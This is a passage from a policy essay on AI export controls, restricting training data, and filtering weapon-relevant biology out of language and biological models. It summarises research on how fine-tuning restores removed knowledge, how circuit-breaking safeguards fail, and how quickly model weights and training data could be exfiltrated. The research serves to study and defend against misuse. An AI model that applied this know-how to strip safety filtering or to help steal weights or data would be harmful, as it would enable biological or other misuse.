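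Comparing companies would also help show whether chips are the main constraint. If they are, developers that rented heavily abroad should fall behind those with large data centres in China. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track advanced chips after sale. If tracking showed that few chips reached China, and Chinese models still kept up, supporters of the controls would have to concede that they fail even when people obey them.

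Moonshot's next major model is due in about January 2027 if the company keeps to its six-month schedule. An on-time release would prove little, because Moonshot could have done most of the training before the February deadline. The model after that, due in mid-2027, will be a much better test.

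## Restricting training data and know-how

A developer with plenty of chips still needs training data and people who know how to use it, and a government could try to restrict either. Data is a chokepoint only if few organisations hold it, others would need a lot of time or money to recreate it, and a model can't learn the same ability from something else.

General text fails the first of these tests. Hugging Face lets anyone download FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text, which is enough to pre-train a 70-billion-parameter model. Three other kinds of data are scarcer: specialist data on dangerous subjects, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, and records of frontier models performing tasks.

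### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Fine-tuning takes few resources mainly because the base model already contains most of the necessary knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that knowledge is missing. They filtered the training data to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

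The filter had two stages. The first looked for key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the first stage had flagged.

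All the models trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered ones did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On questions about the missing subject, they did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. (Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a poor test, because always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent.)

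The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add to an unfiltered model after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

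The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence they tested worked when they combined the abstracts with fine-tuning.

They point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may not add much. That was a fair point about a small model in 2025, but it is less reassuring about a 2026 agent that can search for hundreds of papers, compare them and plan experiments.

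*Deep Ignorance* is the main counterexample to the claim that anyone with the weights can cheaply rebuild a missing ability. The computing is cheap, since 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' training data, but getting the right tokens is expensive. The research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material was fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help, but they say nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dataset affects the results.

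Filtering dangerous text out of training data fails against someone who already has the data, such as a state weapons laboratory, and a state that trains its own models can leave the text in. Filtering therefore works best against small groups that depend on downloaded models.

Filtering training data also works only for knowledge that a developer can separate from other knowledge. A model can be good at chemistry without knowing much about weapons, but finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing it. A developer that filtered out everything useful to a hacker would probably end up with a model too weak at programming to attract programmers.

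### Larger models and stronger filters

Several groups tried the same idea in 2026. Most removed medical material as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, because small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

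*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It also tested an alternative to filtering, in which the model learns each sensitive subject mostly in a small separate module. The developer can delete a module before publishing the model, or switch it on only for trusted customers. In principle, a government could then require a licence for the virology module without restricting the rest of the model. But the researchers tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens per subject, so their results provide little evidence of how well the method would withstand a determined attacker.

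Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the least encouraging result in *DETER*. They fine-tuned a filtered model with about a billion parameters on medical papers, and it matched an unfiltered model after only 100,000 tokens. By the usual formula for training compute, that takes one H100 about two seconds. A stronger method, which regularly interrupted pre-training to make the model worse at predicting medical text, raised the time needed twentyfold, to about 40 seconds.

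These times, measured in seconds, are hard to compare with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

It is also unclear how hard it would be to undo a filter on a frontier model. In *DETER*, undoing a filter took about 100,000 tokens whether the model had 100 million parameters or a billion. Among the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, larger ones generally needed a larger share of their original training to recover, though it stayed below half a percent. If a language model trained with 10^26 operations needed a similar share, undoing the filter would cost about $1 million in chip time, or more if the share kept growing with model size. A government could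 easily afford that, though a hobbyist couldn't.

### Biological models trained without viruses

Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, which learns from DNA, excludes viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. As a result, both models are noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses.

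Fine-tuning restores some of the lost ability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on a small amount of the kind of data its developers had left out. On a task about the effects of mutations in a virus the model had never seen, its score rose from no better than chance (0.5) to 0.59 out of a possible 1. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so someone who wanted that particular ability would have gained little by retraining Evo 2.

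Fine-tuning restores more of a missing capability when the new data closely matches the data that was left out. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning quickly restored performance on close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but helped much less with distant ones. Excluding one species from the training data therefore achieves little if its relatives are still included.

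Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the performance their protein models had lost, but they needed data from the missing families. They take this as encouraging for controls on data, though most of the relevant data is already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open models but doesn't block it, and warns that language models can now help people remove such safeguards. The skill needed for fine-tuning may therefore not be an obstacle for long.

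### Controlling data before anyone publishes it

If a government can't control data that is already published, it can still try to control new data. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea in 2025, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. The higher levels range from general data on viruses to experimental results showing what makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form. The rules would apply only to newly created data.

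Researchers using the most sensitive data would send their programs to a secure computing centre instead of downloading the data. They could train models there but could not take away the weights of any trained on highly hazardous data. This would control weights as well as data, and it looks easier to enforce than an export licence because the centre would hold the data, the chips and the only copy of the model.

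*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, argues for similar restrictions, which governments would keep narrow and reassess regularly. Two related proposals have different aims. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, would restrict the tools themselves according to their risk and check who the users are. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, wants managed access to American biological data largely because the data is scattered and hard to combine. Scientists may accept controls more readily if they get better data in return.

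Controls might slow research in an emergency, a concern that a University of Virginia author who had praised both main proposals raises in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, when officials in Wuhan had confirmed only 41 cases, and vaccine developers started work within days. An exemption would help only if officials granted it that early.

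Nobody knows how much data the controls would need to cover. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs experimental data on what viruses do, not just their genetic sequences, to gain the most worrying abilities. But they admit that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. If larger models generalise well enough, controls on a narrow set of data won't be sufficient. Jaime Yassif of NTI also considers it an open question whether access rules should cover only data on human pathogens or much broader data. Yassif would focus on the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years.

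Existing law already restricts some data and know-how. American export controls cover technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens, but not published information. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has also restricted bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China and several other countries. That rule doesn't cover viral genomes, but it shows that the government can restrict data without classifying it as a weapon.

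### Practice tasks and records of work

A practice task for reinforcement learning consists of a problem, a simulated workplace where the model can try to solve it, and a way to grade the attempt. Good tasks are expensive. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

Programming tasks for training AI models are a poor chokepoint because anyone can make them from public code. In 2025, researchers built SWE-smith, a tool that broke working code in 128 public software projects to produce 50,000 repair tasks. The projects' own tests show whether a repair works. Tasks in law, medicine or engineering are harder to produce because experts usually have to write the problems and the grading rules.

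The US government could forbid American data companies to sell such tasks to Chinese developers. One Chinese team found the quality of its local suppliers poor, so a ban would probably hurt for a while. But China has plenty of lawyers, doctors and engineers, so the effect would be a delay and higher costs.

Records of a frontier model's own work are harder to replace. A company that runs millions of agents can see which approaches succeed, where users step in and what they correct. Competitors that are behind can collect some of this information by distillation, but they can't see how the leading companies use their unreleased models. They can also gather records from their own users, though a weaker model will attempt fewer difficult jobs and succeed at fewer of them.

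An AI company has to guard its best training data at least as carefully as its weights, because the data is easier to steal. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 32 days to send out Kimi K3's weights, but only four and a half hours to send out the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its student models. A limit on outgoing traffic that protects the weights may therefore fail to protect the data.

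### What researchers carry in their heads

Methods take up even less space, and a researcher who knows them can explain them to a new employer without copying a file. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer whose methods are six months ahead of everyone else's can do as much as one with 2.4 times as many chips.

Export law covers some know-how. BIS requires a licence to share technology on its control list, so an engineer needs one to teach a Chinese company how to design certain advanced chips. But the list has no general entry for methods of training language models, and even 4E091 covered the weights but not the training methods. Published papers are exempt, and so is basic research that universities intend to publish.

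BIS can also restrict what Americans do. In October 2022, it barred US citizens and permanent residents without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some of them stopped work within days. A similar rule for AI would not cover many important researchers. In early 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead AI research at ByteDance, and later that year Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist. Researchers who move keep what they learned, although American law can punish them for taking trade secrets.

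Adding training methods to the control list would do a lot of damage to American AI research. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share with one from the United States. Many of them would need a licence to hear about their colleagues' work, unless BIS exempted employees as it did in 2025. Some would presumably leave and take their knowledge with them.

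China also relies less on returning researchers than this might suggest. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had studied or worked in the United States.

Secrecy slows the spread of methods. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. DeepSeek showed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 about four months after o1-preview. It then published its method, and within a week a Berkeley student had reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30. Keeping the method secret gave OpenAI a lead of a few months, though releasing the model had already shown others that the approach worked.

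A method that nobody tries to hide can spread between countries just as fast. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described a training algorithm called Muon in a blog post in December 2024. By February 2025, Moonshot had shown how to use Muon on much larger models, and in July it released Kimi K2, trained with a version of the algorithm. Glarou and Jaggi, who work in Switzerland, used Muon in their experiments on removing dangerous knowledge.

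A company can withhold the methods that give it an advantage and still publish the ones that make models safer. Anthropic researchers, for example, helped write both Rathi and Radford's study of filtering and Roland and colleagues' study of removable modules. A licensing rule for training methods would have to make the same distinction, which would be hard because a technique that removes medical knowledge from a model also shows how a model learns it.
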